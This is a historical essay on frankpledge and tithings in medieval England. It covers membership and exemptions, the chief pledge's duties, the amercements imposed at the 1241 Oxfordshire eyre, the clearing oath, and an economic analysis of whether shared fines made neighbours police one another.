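Some chief pledges paid their lord a few pence to have a particular man removed from their tithing, presumably because they expected trouble from him. If it worked, the payment was worthwhile, since a single escape could cost every member more than that. But unless another tithing accepted the man, the whole village risked a penalty for letting him stay.

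### Householders and followers

Bracton divided the people who should be in frankpledge into two groups with English names: the *husfastene*, who held land and a house, and the *folgheres*, or followers, who served them. A labourer with no land therefore needed sureties as much as his employer did. Bracton added that no one should dismiss a servant until the man had cleared himself of every accusation already made against him, so a master could not escape responsibility for a suspected thief by sacking him.

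The rule for followers is hard to reconcile with Bracton's account of mainpast, the household whose head answered for its members in place of a tithing. Bracton included anyone who received food and clothing, or food and wages, from the head, giving hired household servants as the example. Many followers must have fitted that description. Pollock and Maitland held that a man in mainpast needed no other pledge. If they were right, the followers who had to join a tithing were mainly those who worked for a householder but fed themselves.

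Bracton did not make that division, though it is a sensible one. He worked partly from older law, and Cnut's code had already put household men under two guarantees without explaining how they fitted together. In a village, the practical question was probably whether a ploughman ate at his master's table, which his neighbours would have known.

### Answering for a household

Pollock and Maitland translated mainpast as "loaf-eaters", the people whom a man's hand fed. Bracton's main examples came from great households, where archbishops, bishops, earls, barons and other lords with certain rights of jurisdiction had to act as surety for their knights and for their own stewards, butlers, chamberlains, cooks and bakers. These men in turn answered for their squires and servants. If one of them wronged somebody, his lord had to bring him to justice or pay the penalty for him. Bracton applied the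 same rule to everyone else in mainpast, so a modest householder also answered for his hired man.

The head of a household bore the whole cost, whereas nine neighbours in a tithing could divide it. He also had more control, since he had usually chosen his servants, saw them every day and could stop feeding them. A villager had little say over who joined his tithing and might live half a mile from some of its members. It made sense to put the risk on the person with the most power over the suspect, although a great lord with dozens of servants could hardly have watched them all.

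Mainpast was stricter in some places than in others. Bracton cited the Herefordshire eyre of 1220–21 for a much weaker rule, under which the head of a household answered for a member only if the offender came back after the crime or the head took him in again. There the head paid for sheltering a wrongdoer, while elsewhere he might have to pay for a servant who had run away and never returned.

### Land, rank and holy orders

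Bracton exempted men whose rank, holy orders, freehold, or land or buildings in a city would "suffice" for frankpledge. Pollock and Maitland also list magnates, knights and the kinsmen of knights as exempt. A man could not take a freehold or a town house with him if he fled, so the property already gave the king a kind of security for his appearance. A villein's land legally belonged to his lord and could not serve this purpose, so his neighbours stood as security instead.

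A clergyman's guarantor was his bishop rather than a tithing. In a case of 1220 translated in *Judicial Records (1220-83)*, Hugh Hop-over-Humber accused Thomas of Dean of leading armed men into a park at Cuckfield and fatally shooting Hugh's cousin in the leg with an arrow. Thomas replied that he was a clerk. His brother produced a letter from the bishop of Chichester confirming that Thomas was an acolyte, one of the lower grades of clergy, and claiming him for the church courts. The king's judges handed Thomas over to the bishop, who had to hold him for trial. A tithing would have added little, because the bishop had the authority to keep Thomas and a strong interest in showing that the church could deal with its own offenders.

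It is less clear how many ordinary free men were exempt. Bracton usually required a freehold for exemption, but in one passage he exempted any free man. Clerks in Staffordshire and some other counties applied this wider exemption, recording that a man was not in frankpledge "because he is free". But in Norwich, men who were free in every sense belonged to tithings. Pollock and Maitland concluded that tithings generally consisted of unfree men.

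If so, the social meaning of tithing membership had almost reversed since the eleventh century. Cnut had made membership a condition of enjoying a freeman's rights, but by the thirteenth century a Staffordshire man could stay out of a tithing by showing that he was free. The change probably made the system harsher on the poor, since the better-off men who could most easily have paid a share of a penalty were the most likely to be exempt.

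### Women

Women did not belong to tithings. Bracton used this to explain why a court could not outlaw a woman, since she had never been "in law" as a male of twelve was. If she fled after a felony, the court could instead "waive" her, treating her as someone abandoned. Bracton's reasoning explains why the law used a separate word for women, but he took their exclusion from tithings for granted.

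Many women already had someone responsible for them. A husband had to produce his wife in court, as Summerson notes, and a maidservant who ate her employer's food came within the ordinary definition of mainpast. A widow with her own house had no obvious guarantor, and none for her appears in Bracton's list.

Being outside a tithing did not protect a woman from trial. The judges of 1220 ordered Alice, the wife of William Black, to be burned after she confessed that she had been with her husband when he took part in killing three men and a woman at Barnet.

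### Groups of ten and whole villages

In much of England, a tithing was a group of named people. Pollock and Maitland found that some had twelve members or more. One village might contain several tithings. Each tithing had to produce its own members, while the village had to make sure that every man who had to belong to a tithing was in one.

In the southernmost counties and some western ones, the tithing was an area, and a man belonged to it because he lived there. A whole village formed one tithing, or it contained a few tithings that each covered a hamlet or other separate area. In Kent, people called this district a *borgh*, the same word that meant a surety, and a clerk could record a murder "in the borgh of" Patrixbourne as he might have named a parish. The two duties that were separate elsewhere became one, since a village that was itself a tithing had no residents outside it.

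The Warwickshire village of Spernall seems to have formed a single tithing in 1221. After the five men whom Agnes had accused of helping to kill her husband fled, the clerk recorded that all of them were "in the frankpledge of the township". He did not name a smaller group or a chief pledge. One of them, Michael, was the village reeve and would normally have been among the men representing Spernall in court. The clerk may have been abbreviating, but if the five had belonged to different groups of ten, he would have had good reason to record which ones.

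Members of a ten-man tithing could know one another well and had a clear interest in each other's whereabouts, but somebody had to reorganise the groups as people died, moved and grew up. A territorial tithing didn't need reorganising and spread the penalty among more people. This also gave each member less reason to care, because a man who shared a half-mark penalty with fifty neighbours owed less than twopence.

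### Counties without frankpledge

Neither form existed everywhere. In the mid-thirteenth century, the men of Shropshire told the authorities that nobody in their county was in a tithing. At the end of the century, a Westmorland jury declared that frankpledge, tithings, mainpast and the murder fine had never applied north of the Trent.

Both groups had an interest in saying so, because each of these customs cost money. The Westmorland jurors also claimed too much. The Trent runs through the Midlands, and Pollock and Maitland observed that the real boundary probably lay further north. But Pollock and Maitland also doubted that frankpledge had reached any part of the old kingdom of Northumbria, which included Yorkshire and the counties between it and Scotland.

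It is unclear whether Yorkshire had frankpledge. The Yorkshire term *tenmannetale* in the Laws of Edward the Confessor implies that it did, but Pollock and Maitland found the word elsewhere only as the name of a payment. When Richard I took two shillings from every carucate, a unit of ploughland, in 1194, the chronicler Roger of Howden wrote that the tax's old name was *Temantale*. The payment might once have come from groups of ten men, but a tax on ploughland is poor evidence that those groups were still answering for fugitives.

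The change was abrupt on the Welsh border. The roll of 1221 shows that Gloucestershire had tithings, but neighbouring Herefordshire had none. Bracton also recorded the weak form of mainpast for Herefordshire, so a lord there was less liable for a servant who fled, and there was no tithing to pay when a tenant did.

### The chief pledge

Each tithing had a head, called the chief pledge, tithingman or headborough in much of the country and the *borsholder*, or elder of the borgh, in Kent. The other members owed him some obedience. The Laws of Edward the Confessor also describe him as a judge of small disputes, but Pollock and Maitland dismissed this as a fable.

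In some places the members elected the head of their tithing. The Hundred Rolls, the records of Edward I's inquiry into local abuses, include a complaint from Kent that an official had seized a man's goods to force him to serve as borsholder "without the election of his borgh". The complaint shows that the men there expected to choose their borsholder, and that an official could ignore them.

The chief pledge, or tithingman, had to attend the sheriff's tourn or a lord's court on behalf of the others, and lost working days by doing so. In Morden, a Surrey village that belonged to Westminster Abbey, the chief pledge went twice a year with the reeve and four other tenants, according to Hopkins's *Medieval Morden*. Pollock and Maitland thought that the tithingman in the southern counties was normally the reeve himself, so who held the role must have varied even within the south.

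Every member was supposed to attend the view, but the chief pledges usually went alone, often bringing a sum of money that the court accepted in place of the other members' attendance. A chief pledge who could not collect the money from his neighbours presumably had to pay it himself.

The chief pledge's duties also became more unpleasant. At first he had to help bring to court members of his tithing whom others had accused. After the Assize of Clarendon in 1166, chief pledges increasingly had to report offences too, and in many lords' courts they formed the jury that did so. A chief pledge might have to name a neighbour as a thief, make sure the man did not run away, and go on living beside the man's family. If he kept quiet, he risked trouble with the court.

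### Strangers, lodgers and travellers

A lodger became his host's responsibility on the third night. Bracton, quoting the old English names for the stages, called the visitor *uncuth* (unknown) on the first night, a guest on the second, and *hoghenehine* (a member of the host's household) on the third. The rule allowed ordinary hospitality to a traveller but made it risky to keep one for long, because the host might have to answer for a man he barely knew.

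Towns had a similar rule, without the three nights' grace. In the Ames Foundation's translation, the Assize of Clarendon forbids anyone in a city or borough to receive men in his house or on his land unless he will produce them before the justice if required, or they are in frankpledge. A landlord could therefore take in a lodger who belonged to a tithing, or accept responsibility himself for producing one who did not.

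A newcomer to a village needed a place in a tithing, which a chief pledge could give him. The chief pledge had little reason to do so, since the tithing could not expel the man if he later came under suspicion. If he stayed without joining, the village was liable. Under Henry II, the exchequer recorded an amercement on the township of Midwinter for receiving a man who was not in frankpledge. Unless a newcomer had relatives or an employer to vouch for him, the villagers could avoid both risks only by refusing to let him settle. The system therefore encouraged the exclusion of strangers that Summerson describes.

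Bracton exempted from tithing membership anyone who travelled from place to place and did not stay in one more than another. Charging a village for a pedlar who had passed through it would have been unfair, but the exemption left outside the tithings many of the people whom settled villagers most distrusted.

Thomas of Lyminge was one of these unattached men. He was caught with a band of robbers at St Albans and told the judges that he had no lord, was not in frankpledge and had no pledge of any kind. They ordered him hanged because he refused a jury and had "nothing in his favour". He had already confessed to robbery in the abbot's court, so his lack of a surety did not by itself condemn him. But it meant that nobody was obliged to speak for him and that the king had nobody to charge if he escaped.

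### Counting the men in tithings

Historians can now use enrolment lists and payments to study population. In some Essex manors, the tithings paid a yearly due, the tithing-penny, at a fixed rate for each male aged twelve or over. Dividing the total by the rate gives the number of males enrolled. Poos (1991), in *Population aggregates over time*, used such figures to follow the population of sixteen communities in central and northern Essex. For some of them, he explains in *A Rural Society after the Black Death*, the yearly numbers run from the late thirteenth century to the late sixteenth.

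These communities differed greatly in size. Poos's charts, reproduced by the University of Toronto, use a scale of up to 300 males for Great Waltham and High Easter, but 100 or less for places such as Margaret Roding and Cressing. If each tithing had ten members, a large village could have filled twenty or more and a small one only a few. The totals do not show how evenly the men were divided, so we cannot tell from them how often a tithing had exactly ten members.

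Tithing counts have a great advantage because they depend on residence. A count should include the tenant of a holding, his grown sons, his lodger and the labourer in the cottage behind, whereas a rent list names only the tenant. But tithing counts leave out women, boys under twelve, clergy and travellers, and may also omit free men and servants in mainpast. A historian who wants the total population has to estimate how many people are missing.

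Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen (2011), in *English Medieval Population*, put children under fifteen at 37.5 per cent of the English population in 1377. If about 30 per cent were under twelve, and there were as many women as men, a village with 100 males in tithings would have had about 290 people. Any exempt or missing men would make the true population higher.

Poos tested the tithing figures against the poll tax of 1377 in a sample of Essex parishes. The comparison supported an earlier estimate that the tax collectors had missed only about 5 per cent of the people who should have paid, whereas the economic historian Michael Postan had suggested 25 per cent. Broadberry and colleagues settled on 10 per cent for the country as a whole. Because the two records were made for different purposes, their agreement suggests that they covered settled residents fairly well, but both the tax collector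 and the chief pledge could easily have missed vagrants and men in hiding.

Essex is also a poor guide to the rest of England. In four Essex parishes, the number of males kept falling in the second quarter of the fourteenth century, while Broadberry and colleagues estimate that the national population recovered from 4.12 million in 1325 to 4.81 million in 1348. They suggest that young men were leaving for London, which would have reduced tithing totals just as deaths did.

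## What a tithing owed when a member was accused

A tithing was responsible to the king for producing an accused member in court. Other people did most of the work of catching him, and the king's justices could penalise each of them separately. A village that let a killer escape could owe several times as much as the killer's own tithing.

### From the alarm to the prison

One Sunday evening in August 1266, Henry Colburn of Barford in Bedfordshire went out for a tankard of beer and did not come home. His mother, Agnes, went looking for him early the next morning and found his body, with seven knife wounds in the chest and belly and more in the head and throat. According to the coroner's roll in *Judicial Records (1220-83)*, she raised the hue at once and people went in pursuit. As the finder of the body, she also had to name two men as pledges.

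The coroner, Simon Read, held an inquest with the men of Barford and three neighbouring villages. They said that Gilbert, son of Margaret, had killed Henry and that they also suspected two men and two women. Those four appeared at the county court and went to the sheriff's gaol. Gilbert had apparently fled, since the coroner recorded only that he had no movable goods. The sheriff had to answer for the four prisoners. If Gilbert belonged to a tithing, its other members could expect a penalty at the next eyre.

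The Oxfordshire eyre of 1241 is a better guide to the cost of such failures. *The Oxfordshire Eyre, 1241* (Cooper, 1989) prints the justices' findings on crimes since the eyre of 1235 and a list of the penalties they imposed. Even finding a body could lead to penalties. Alditha, who had found her son dead at Checkendon, did not come to the eyre, and her two sureties owed half a mark. The villagers of Mongewell told the justices that Linota, who had also found a body, had died. The jurors knew she was alive, and the village owed 20 shillings for the false report.

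The whole village had to join the pursuit, whichever tithing the suspect came from. Sydenham owed 40 shillings for failing to chase a killer. Pollock and Maitland explain that a village was liable if someone killed a person there in the daytime and the villagers did not arrest the killer. They could find no law that had created this duty and thought it was a very old custom.

At Spernall, the villagers could have arrested the suspects without a chase. Thomas, whom the justices later hanged for killing Agnes's husband, kept coming and going to work his land, and his five alleged accomplices also stayed in the village. The justices put Spernall in mercy for not arresting the men, and again because the five, who had since fled, had belonged to its frankpledge.

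Anyone who held a prisoner had to pay if the prisoner escaped. The abbot of Battle owed 100 shillings because a thief had got out of his prison at Crowmarsh. Richard, son of Odo, caught and locked up a man who had stolen three lambs. When the man escaped, Richard paid 50 shillings to the sheriff and 50 to the bailiff of the hundred. His total was also 100 shillings, fifteen times the half-mark that a tithing commonly owed for a fugitive.

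Courts could release a suspect to others who guaranteed that he would appear. In 1220, the king's judges handed a man accused of receiving two stolen horses to the village of Walthamstow, which had to produce him when they summoned him. More often a suspect found individual sureties. Peter Rufus of Hook Norton found twelve in Oxfordshire. When he failed to appear, the twelve owed two marks between them, or nearly 27 pence each. That was about three times what each man would pay if nine men shared a half-mark.

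Peter also belonged to a tithing, which the justices put in mercy as well. Extra sureties therefore did not release a tithing from its duty. They gave the court more people to charge and the suspect's friends a larger stake in his return.

The court rolls seldom show a tithing doing anything before it has to pay. One exception is a case from Berrick Salome, where Miles Kachepappe came under suspicion after a fatal fight. John Triete and "his whole tithing" stood surety for his appearance. When Miles did not answer at first, the justices put him and the tithing in mercy. He came later, and the jurors said he had started the fight by hitting someone else but had not touched the dead man. The justices acquitted him.

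The list of penalties for that hundred has no charge against the Berrick tithing. The justices may have excused the tithing because Miles had turned up after all. But the list also leaves out other tithings whose members never came, so the clerk may have omitted Berrick by mistake.

### When the suspect did not come

As in Gloucestershire, the Oxfordshire clerks usually recorded a suspect's tithing only if he had fled. William at Well came to court, where the justices ordered him hanged for theft, and the clerks did not record his tithing. William Belche, suspected of stealing pigs, ran away, and the justices put the tithing of Richard Thedric of Whitehill in mercy.

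The law then dealt with the fugitive and his property as well as his neighbours. The justices ordered the county court to call for him and outlaw him if he did not appear. Sometimes the victim's family had already had him outlawed. After Walter, son of Adam, killed Henry le Harper at Chalgrove with a blow from a stick, Henry's wife, Joan, pursued him in the county court until it outlawed him.

The fugitive's movable goods went to the king. Local men valued them, and the sheriff, or sometimes a lord's bailiff, had to account for the money. Many fugitives had nothing, but three men who burned down Thomas of Warblington's house at Barford St John left goods worth £7 8s. 10d., more than twenty times a half-mark. The entry records none of this money going to Thomas.

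If the fugitive held free land, the king could take it for a year and a day before it returned to the lord. When Peter Hereward fled after his wife was found dead in the Thames, the king held his land at Chislehampton for that period and then gave it to Denise of Wittenham, presumably its lord.

A victim could sometimes recover a stolen animal or object. A reeve named Robert traced his lady's missing ox to Geoffrey Barnard, who said he had paid another man eightpence to hire it for a year. That man had since escaped from prison. The jurors believed Geoffrey, so the justices acquitted him and returned the ox to Robert. But if the thief had eaten or sold the ox, his tithing would not have had to replace it.

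### What the justices asked

The twelve jurors from each hundred brought written answers to a list of questions called the articles. They also gave the justices a secret list of suspects for the sheriff to arrest. For each person who had fled, the justices had to establish whether the jurors suspected him, whether he had been in a tithing, and what goods he had left.

An accused man who had fled could usually come home if the jurors did not suspect him. If they did, the clerk recorded the order for outlawry, then identified the tithing by its chief pledge's name and added "so in mercy". The roll does not show how the chief pledge divided the cost among the other members, some of whom may have paid late or not at all.

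When a group of suspects fled, the justices could hold a different tithing responsible for each man, or none at all. Adam Feyrbek, John Fisher and John, son of Gunnild, fled after the jurors of Pyrton hundred accused them of theft. Adam and John, son of Gunnild, belonged to different tithings, so the justices charged both tithings. John Fisher lived across the Thames at Clapcot in Berkshire, which put him outside the Oxfordshire tithings, and nobody paid for him at this eyre.

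When a suspect had lived elsewhere, the justices sometimes ordered an inquiry there. They did this in the case of the chaplain of Taynton and his clerk, who had tied a boy to a horse's tail because he would not study. The horse bolted and dragged the boy to death. Both men confessed and left the country. Because they had lived at Faringdon, in Berkshire, the justices left the remaining questions for an inquiry in that county.

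According to Summerson, 56 of the 162 Gloucestershire fugitives of 1221 had definitely belonged to tithings and 25 to households whose heads answered for them. Another 38 had belonged to neither, and the clerks did not record whether the rest had belonged to either.

### Tithing, village, hundred and household

The justices did not take one penalty and divide it. They charged each body for its own failure, so a single crime could produce several debts. These cases come from Cooper's edition of the Oxfordshire roll:

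| Fugitive and accusation | What the justices found | Who was liable |
|---|---|---|
| Walter, son of Adam: killing at Chalgrove | He was in a tithing; the village did not pursue him; nobody proved that the dead man was English | Village, 4 marks; tithing and hundred, no more than 1 mark each |
| Ralph, son of Richard: killing at Lidstone | He was in a tithing | Tithing, half a mark |
| Robert Smith: theft of cloth at Deddington | He was in a tithing; he escaped from the town prison | Tithing, half a mark; town, 100 shillings |
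| Henry Ferthing: killing his wife at Steeple Barton | He lived in the village outside frankpledge | Village, 2 marks |
| Harry de Paterhull: killing a man at Sydenham | He was in the abbot of Thame's household; the village did not pursue him | Abbot, sum left blank; village, 40 shillings |

The men in Walter's tithing at Chalgrove were also villagers and residents of the hundred. Unless they were exempt, they probably had to contribute to all three penalties, of which the village's four marks was the largest. Chalgrove's failure to chase Walter would therefore have cost them more than their own failure to produce him.

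A village risked a larger penalty by leaving a man out of a tithing. Steeple Barton owed two marks for Henry Ferthing, four times the usual half-mark. If Henry had belonged to a tithing, a smaller group would have had to pay, but it would have owed much less.

At Deddington, the men in Robert Smith's tithing had to pay even though he had already been caught. He broke out of the town prison, took refuge in a church, confessed and swore to leave England. The sheriff had already taken 100 shillings from the town for the escape, and the justices set that matter aside for discussion, perhaps because they doubted his right to the money. The justices still put the tithing in mercy, making it liable to a money penalty, because Robert had not stood trial.

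The hundred's liability for the murder fine had little to do with frankpledge. By 1241 the justices were imposing the fine even for some obvious accidents. Wootton hundred owed six marks for a group of deaths that included three unsolved killings and a man who fell from a boat and drowned. This was far less than the 46 marks due under earlier laws for one murdered Frenchman.

Some landowners had exemptions from the hundred's penalties, and the clerk noted that Wootton's six marks did not apply to their land. Pollock and Maitland found many complaints about such exemptions, because every exempt village left its neighbours more to pay.

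The head of a household was liable in the same way as a tithing. At Oxford, the justices put a widow called Lettice in mercy because Roger Waterman, a member of her household, had killed a Scottish clerk and fled. As a woman, Lettice could not belong to a tithing, but she still had to answer for Roger, who did not belong to one either. When Walter Beaufiz of Hanwell killed a man and fled, the justices could not collect anything from his household because its head, the local parson, had died. A tithing could replace a dead member, so it was more likely than a household to have someone the king could charge.

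When an accused man had no tithing, sometimes nobody was liable for him. Peter Hereward was not in a tithing because he was a free man, and the justices did not charge his village for that. A London entry published by British History Online concerns Richard, a servant who went with his master to kill a Jewish couple, Joce and Henna, in June 1239. Richard escaped, and he had no goods and no tithing "because he was a stranger", so the justices could only order him outlawed.

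### Clearing the tithing by oath

The Laws of Edward the Confessor, the private law-book from the 1130s, describe a more forgiving procedure. If one of the ten men offended and ran away, the justice gave the other nine a month and a day to find him. If they found him, he had to pay for the damage out of his own property and might also face physical punishment.

If the tithing could not find the accused member, its head could try to clear the group by oath. He brought two of its best men and asked each of the three nearest tithings for its head and two of its best men, which made twelve people including himself. He swore with their support that his tithing had taken no part in the crime or the escape.

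This oath tested the tithing's reputation, because nine of the twelve came from outside it and would have been reluctant to risk a false oath for people they distrusted. They only had to support the tithing's denial that it had helped the man, not prove that it had watched him closely before he fled or searched hard for him.

If the head could not find enough people to swear, the tithing had to repair the damage, using the fugitive's property first and its own when that ran out. It also had to pay the justice whatever a lawful judgement required. The nine then swore on their own that they were innocent and promised that if they ever found the fugitive, they would bring him to justice or report where he was.

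It is hard to know whether any tithing went through all this. The book claims to describe English law before the Conquest, but Pollock and Maitland thought its unsupported statements showed little more than what someone in the twelfth century would have liked the law to be.

The clearing oath has some support in other texts. The Ten Articles of William I also required a fugitive's pledges to clear themselves of any part in his escape. The *Leis Willelme*, a French law-book presented as the customs William I confirmed, gave an ordinary surety a month and a day to find an accused thief who had run away. If he failed, he had to swear with eleven others that he had neither known the man was a thief nor helped him to flee. The time limit and the twelve-man oath in the Laws of Edward therefore had some basis, though the writer may have been the first to imagine a tithing using them.

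In both the Ten Articles and the *Leis Willelme*, the sureties had to pay as well as swear. The oath protected them from the more serious accusation of helping a criminal. Only the Laws of Edward appear to excuse them from paying if the oath succeeded. That exemption is the least reliable part of the procedure, because it would have made the guarantee worth much less to the victim and the king.

Later lawyers still read the book. Pollock and Maitland noticed that Bracton borrowed from the same chapter when he described a lord's duty to answer for his household, so we cannot treat the two texts as independent evidence when they agree.

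There are no court records from the 1130s to settle the question. By 1241, the Oxfordshire justices were penalising a fugitive's tithing as soon as it was named, and their clerks mention no month's grace or supporting oath from the neighbours. The justices imposed the penalty at the same session where they ordered the county court to start calling for the man, so the tithing was penalised before anyone knew whether he would answer. However, it had often had several years to look for him before the justices arrived.

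### From the value of the ox to half a mark

Earlier guarantors risked much larger sums, at least on parchment:

| Text | Who answered for the fugitive | What they owed |
|---|---|---|
| I Æthelred, about 1000 | His surety | The value of the stolen goods to the accuser, and his wergild to the lord: 1,000 pence for an ordinary West Saxon freeman |
| Ten Articles of William I | His pledges | The amount claimed |
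| *Leis Willelme*, twelfth century | His surety | The value of the stolen goods and, under West Saxon custom, another five pounds, or 1,200 pence |
| Laws of Edward the Confessor, 1130s | His tithing, if it could not clear itself | The damage, and a payment to the justice |
| Oxfordshire eyre, 1241 | His tithing | Usually 80 pence and sometimes 120, all to the king |

Under the *Leis Willelme*, the accuser received 20 shillings of the five-pound penalty, plus the value of his goods. The king received the other four pounds. By 1241, a man who had lost an ox to a fugitive received nothing from the tithing's penalty.

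Earlier sureties could usually avoid payment by producing the man, so their liability had always depended on failing to produce him. But the way the law calculated the debt changed. In Æthelred's time, a surety took over what the fugitive owed, so he paid more if the thief had stolen a horse than if he had stolen a pig. In 1241, the justices charged a tithing half a mark for a man who had killed somebody and the same for a man suspected of stealing two colts. The clerk recorded both penalties as being for the man's "flight".

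Changes in criminal law help to explain this. In the older system, an offender could often settle a wrong with money, and his surety could pay it for him. Pollock and Maitland place the decisive change in the later twelfth century, when execution replaced many of the old payments for serious crimes. A tithing could not serve a death sentence for one of its members, so if the king wanted the others to lose something when a suspect escaped, he had to punish them for a failure of their own.

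The king had also come to receive most of the money. He took the felon's goods and the tithing's penalty, so the justices had little reason to calculate the victim's loss. A standard charge was quicker when they had hundreds of cases. They charged tithings half a mark, but the sum was not specific to tithings, since Amaury de Sulham owed the same amount for missing the first day of the eyre.

The fall may have been smaller than it looks in the table. The early figures are the sums set by law, and courts around the year 1000 may often have settled for less than a wergild. On the other hand, prices rose sharply around 1200, so 80 pence was worth much less in 1241 than under Æthelred.

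The case of William Yve, the reeve of Stoke, shows how detached the penalty had become from the original wrong. He fled after being accused of stealing some malt. The justices allowed him to return, and then heard that he had really fled because he could not produce his accounts. They gave up the king's claim to the value of his goods, six marks, but his tithing still appears on the list of penalties, owing half a mark "for the flight of William Yve".

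## Did shared fines make neighbours police one another?

A tithing that lost a suspect usually owed half a mark, so its members had a joint reason to catch him. But catching him meant leaving their own work, and each man would save only his own share of the penalty. That share could be worth some effort in a small tithing, but in a large one it was seldom enough to make members act unless somebody forced them to help or they had other reasons to want the man in court.

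### One man's share

Suppose that n men share an amercement of A pence. One of them could help to prevent an escape, perhaps by joining a search or sitting up all night with a suspect. This costs him c pence in lost work and trouble, and it lowers the chance of an escape by d. On average he saves himself d × A / n. If he thinks only about money and acts alone, he will make the effort only if

d × A / n > c

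His effort saves the group d × A, so the group gains whenever d × A is greater than c. When the group would gain but he would not, he has a reason to stay at home and hope that someone else goes, which economists call free-riding.

Suppose A is 80 pence, d is 0.3 and c is 2 pence. In a tithing of ten, a man who makes the effort saves 0.3 × 80 / 10, or 2.4 pence. That is more than the effort costs him, so he acts. In a tithing of forty, he would save only 0.6 pence, so he does not act, although his effort would save the group 24 pence. He breaks even in a tithing of twelve.

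The value of A comes from the Oxfordshire eyre of 1241, where the justices usually charged a tithing 80 pence. They sometimes charged 120, which would move the break-even point to eighteen men. The value of c is a guess, because nobody wrote down what a search cost. Unskilled workers earned about 1.3 pence a day in the later thirteenth century, so 2 pence was about a day and a half's wages, which seems reasonable for a chase and a night on guard. A long watch cost far more. At the same wage, a man who served every day of the forty-day guard on the church at Fosdyke would have given up 52 pence.

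No medieval source gives a value for d, but it must have fallen quickly after a crime. Richard the forester, a royal bailiff, told the Gloucester justices in 1221 that he and many others had chased John Spirewin, who had just killed a man at St Briavels in a quarrel over dice. They caught him with the bloody knife in his hand. Because they caught him within minutes, he was hanged rather than outlawed. A week later, the same men could have searched the Forest of Dean for days without finding him.

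Spirewin was still defending himself with the knife, so trying to catch him carried some danger. Suppose a pursuer had a one in a hundred chance of an injury that kept him from working for a year, losing him 250 days' wages at 1.3 pence a day. That risk adds more than 3 pence to c. The effort then no longer pays for one man, even in a tithing of ten, though it still pays for the group.

People went after armed men anyway, as Summerson emphasises. Some were surely angry or afraid for their own houses, and others may have felt ashamed to stay indoors while a neighbour shouted for help. None of these motives depended on how many men would share a penalty.

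The formula also assumes that one man's effort is useful by itself, which is often wrong when the suspect has a knife. Suppose four men together raise the chance of holding him by 0.8, while three achieve nothing. In a tithing of ten, the fourth man then expects to save 6.4 pence by joining in, but only if he believes the other three are coming. The hue and cry helped because everyone heard the alarm at once and knew that the others had heard it too.

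Villagers had a further reason to pursue a killer because the village was penalised if they didn't. Chalgrove owed four marks, or 640 pence, for not chasing Walter, son of Adam. If sixty men shared that sum and d was again 0.3, each would have saved 3.2 pence by making the effort, compared with 0.4 pence if they had shared the usual half-mark. A larger penalty could therefore offset the smaller share each man owed in a larger group.

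The justices also judged a village by whether its people had pursued the killer, whereas a tithing owed money if its member was missing, however hard the others had looked for him. A man who thought the suspect had already crossed into the next county could still protect his village by joining the chase, but he had little reason to join it for his tithing's sake.

### Neighbours, kin and the gallows

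By helping to deliver a neighbour to court, a man in a tithing of ten could save his share of the half-mark fine, a little under ninepence, but the neighbour might hang. Many people would have paid ninepence to avoid that, and if the suspect was a brother or a son, even the whole fine can hardly have mattered. English juries often described killings in hot blood as self-defence so that the killer could get a pardon, and Summerson mentions convicted felons whom people rescued on the way to the gallows.

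One Gloucestershire father drove his son away after the son was suspected of theft. Summerson says the father was doing what every law-abiding person should have done, and is not surprised that many others did not do the same. But the father had not brought his son to court, so if the son belonged to a tithing, its members could have owed half a mark for his absence.

The courts accepted that some people could not turn a suspect away. At the Surrey eyre of 1255, Alice, the wife of the outlaw William le Sleghe, faced a charge of harbouring him. The justices acquitted her because she was married to him "and could not refuse him", but they made no such allowance for a brother or a friend.

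Whole villages sometimes protected a suspect. In 1221, the Gloucestershire jurors reported that Roger of Meon and his brother had killed William, son of Henry, and fled. The villages of Meon and Admington had kept quiet about Roger, and Admington had also falsely reported the death of William's widow, Hawise, who had accused the brothers. The justices penalised both villages, but further inquiry showed that Roger had only been present at the killing. His neighbours had lied to protect an apparently innocent man. The half-mark fine gave a tithing as much reason to hand over an innocent man as a guilty one.

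Villagers had less reason than the king to catch a thief who had run away, even if they hated him. They might have liked to see him hang, but he was no longer stealing from them, so most of the benefit of an arrest went to people in the next county, who would otherwise have had to deal with him. Fining the tithing if he escaped gave its members a further reason to catch him.

A fugitive could also take refuge in a church. Duggan (2019) points out in *Protecting Peasants from Punishment?* that the crown protected him there from the same people it expected to chase him. Neighbours who did not want a man to die could therefore pursue him as far as the church door. This did not reliably save them money, as Robert Smith's tithing at Deddington found.

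### Who could make the others help?

A chief pledge could in principle prevent free-riding by ordering men to search and punishing those who refused. In the illustrative tithing of forty, a member's effort costs him 2 pence and saves him only 0.6, so a penalty of 1.5 pence for staying at home would be enough to make him search. The group could easily afford to enforce this, since each useful effort saves it 24 pence.

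It is doubtful whether chief pledges had this power, since they probably did not judge their members. A chief pledge also had to live among these men. He would have become unpopular if he had forced one of them to search for his own cousin, and the other members would have kept most of the money saved. He may have cared more than they did about avoiding the fine, because the clerk recorded the debt under his name and he presumably had to collect it.

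Mutual policing could fail badly where a tithing covered a whole village, as at Spernall. Agnes pursued the five alleged accomplices at several sessions of the county court, but the justices found that nobody had arrested or outlawed them, according to *Judicial Records (1220-83)*. The man best placed to organise an arrest, Michael the reeve, was one of the five. The other villagers may have feared the five, been fond of them, or thought Agnes was wrong.

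Local officials could put pressure on individuals more quickly than the king's justices could. In 1255, jurors reported that the bailiffs of Faversham hundred in Kent had taken money from villages and individuals for failing to follow the hue after raising it, and for lodging unknown criminals. Some of this was probably extortion, but the threat of being charged still gave a man a personal reason to join a chase, because he could not share a charge against himself with nine neighbours.

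### Waiting for the justices

By the later thirteenth century the eyre reached each county only once every seven years on average, according to Musson's *Social Exclusivity or Justice for All?*. The gaps were uneven. Cooper lists Oxfordshire eyres in 1241, 1247, 1252, 1260, 1261, 1268 and 1285, so if a man fled in 1269, the justices would not have asked his neighbours about it for sixteen years.

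With a visit every seven years, the average wait was three and a half years. Suppose a villager cared a tenth less about a penalty for each year before he had to pay it. The 2.4 pence he could save in a tithing of ten would then feel like about 1.7 pence, too little to justify the effort. If he expected to wait nine years, the average wait in Gloucestershire between 1203 and 1221, it would feel like 0.9 pence. He might also die or move away in the meantime, or hope that the clerk would forget his tithing.

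The delay before the penalty gave members more time to find the fugitive, but this helped little if he had left the county. The first hours mattered most for catching him, and that was when the penalty was furthest off.

The shared penalty gave members still less reason to watch one another when nobody had committed a crime. If one member of a ten-man tithing fled every twenty years, the penalty would average 0.4 pence a year for each man. Watching that prevented three escapes in ten would save him about an eighth of a penny a year. That was roughly an hour's wages, too little for any villager to spend many evenings following his neighbours.

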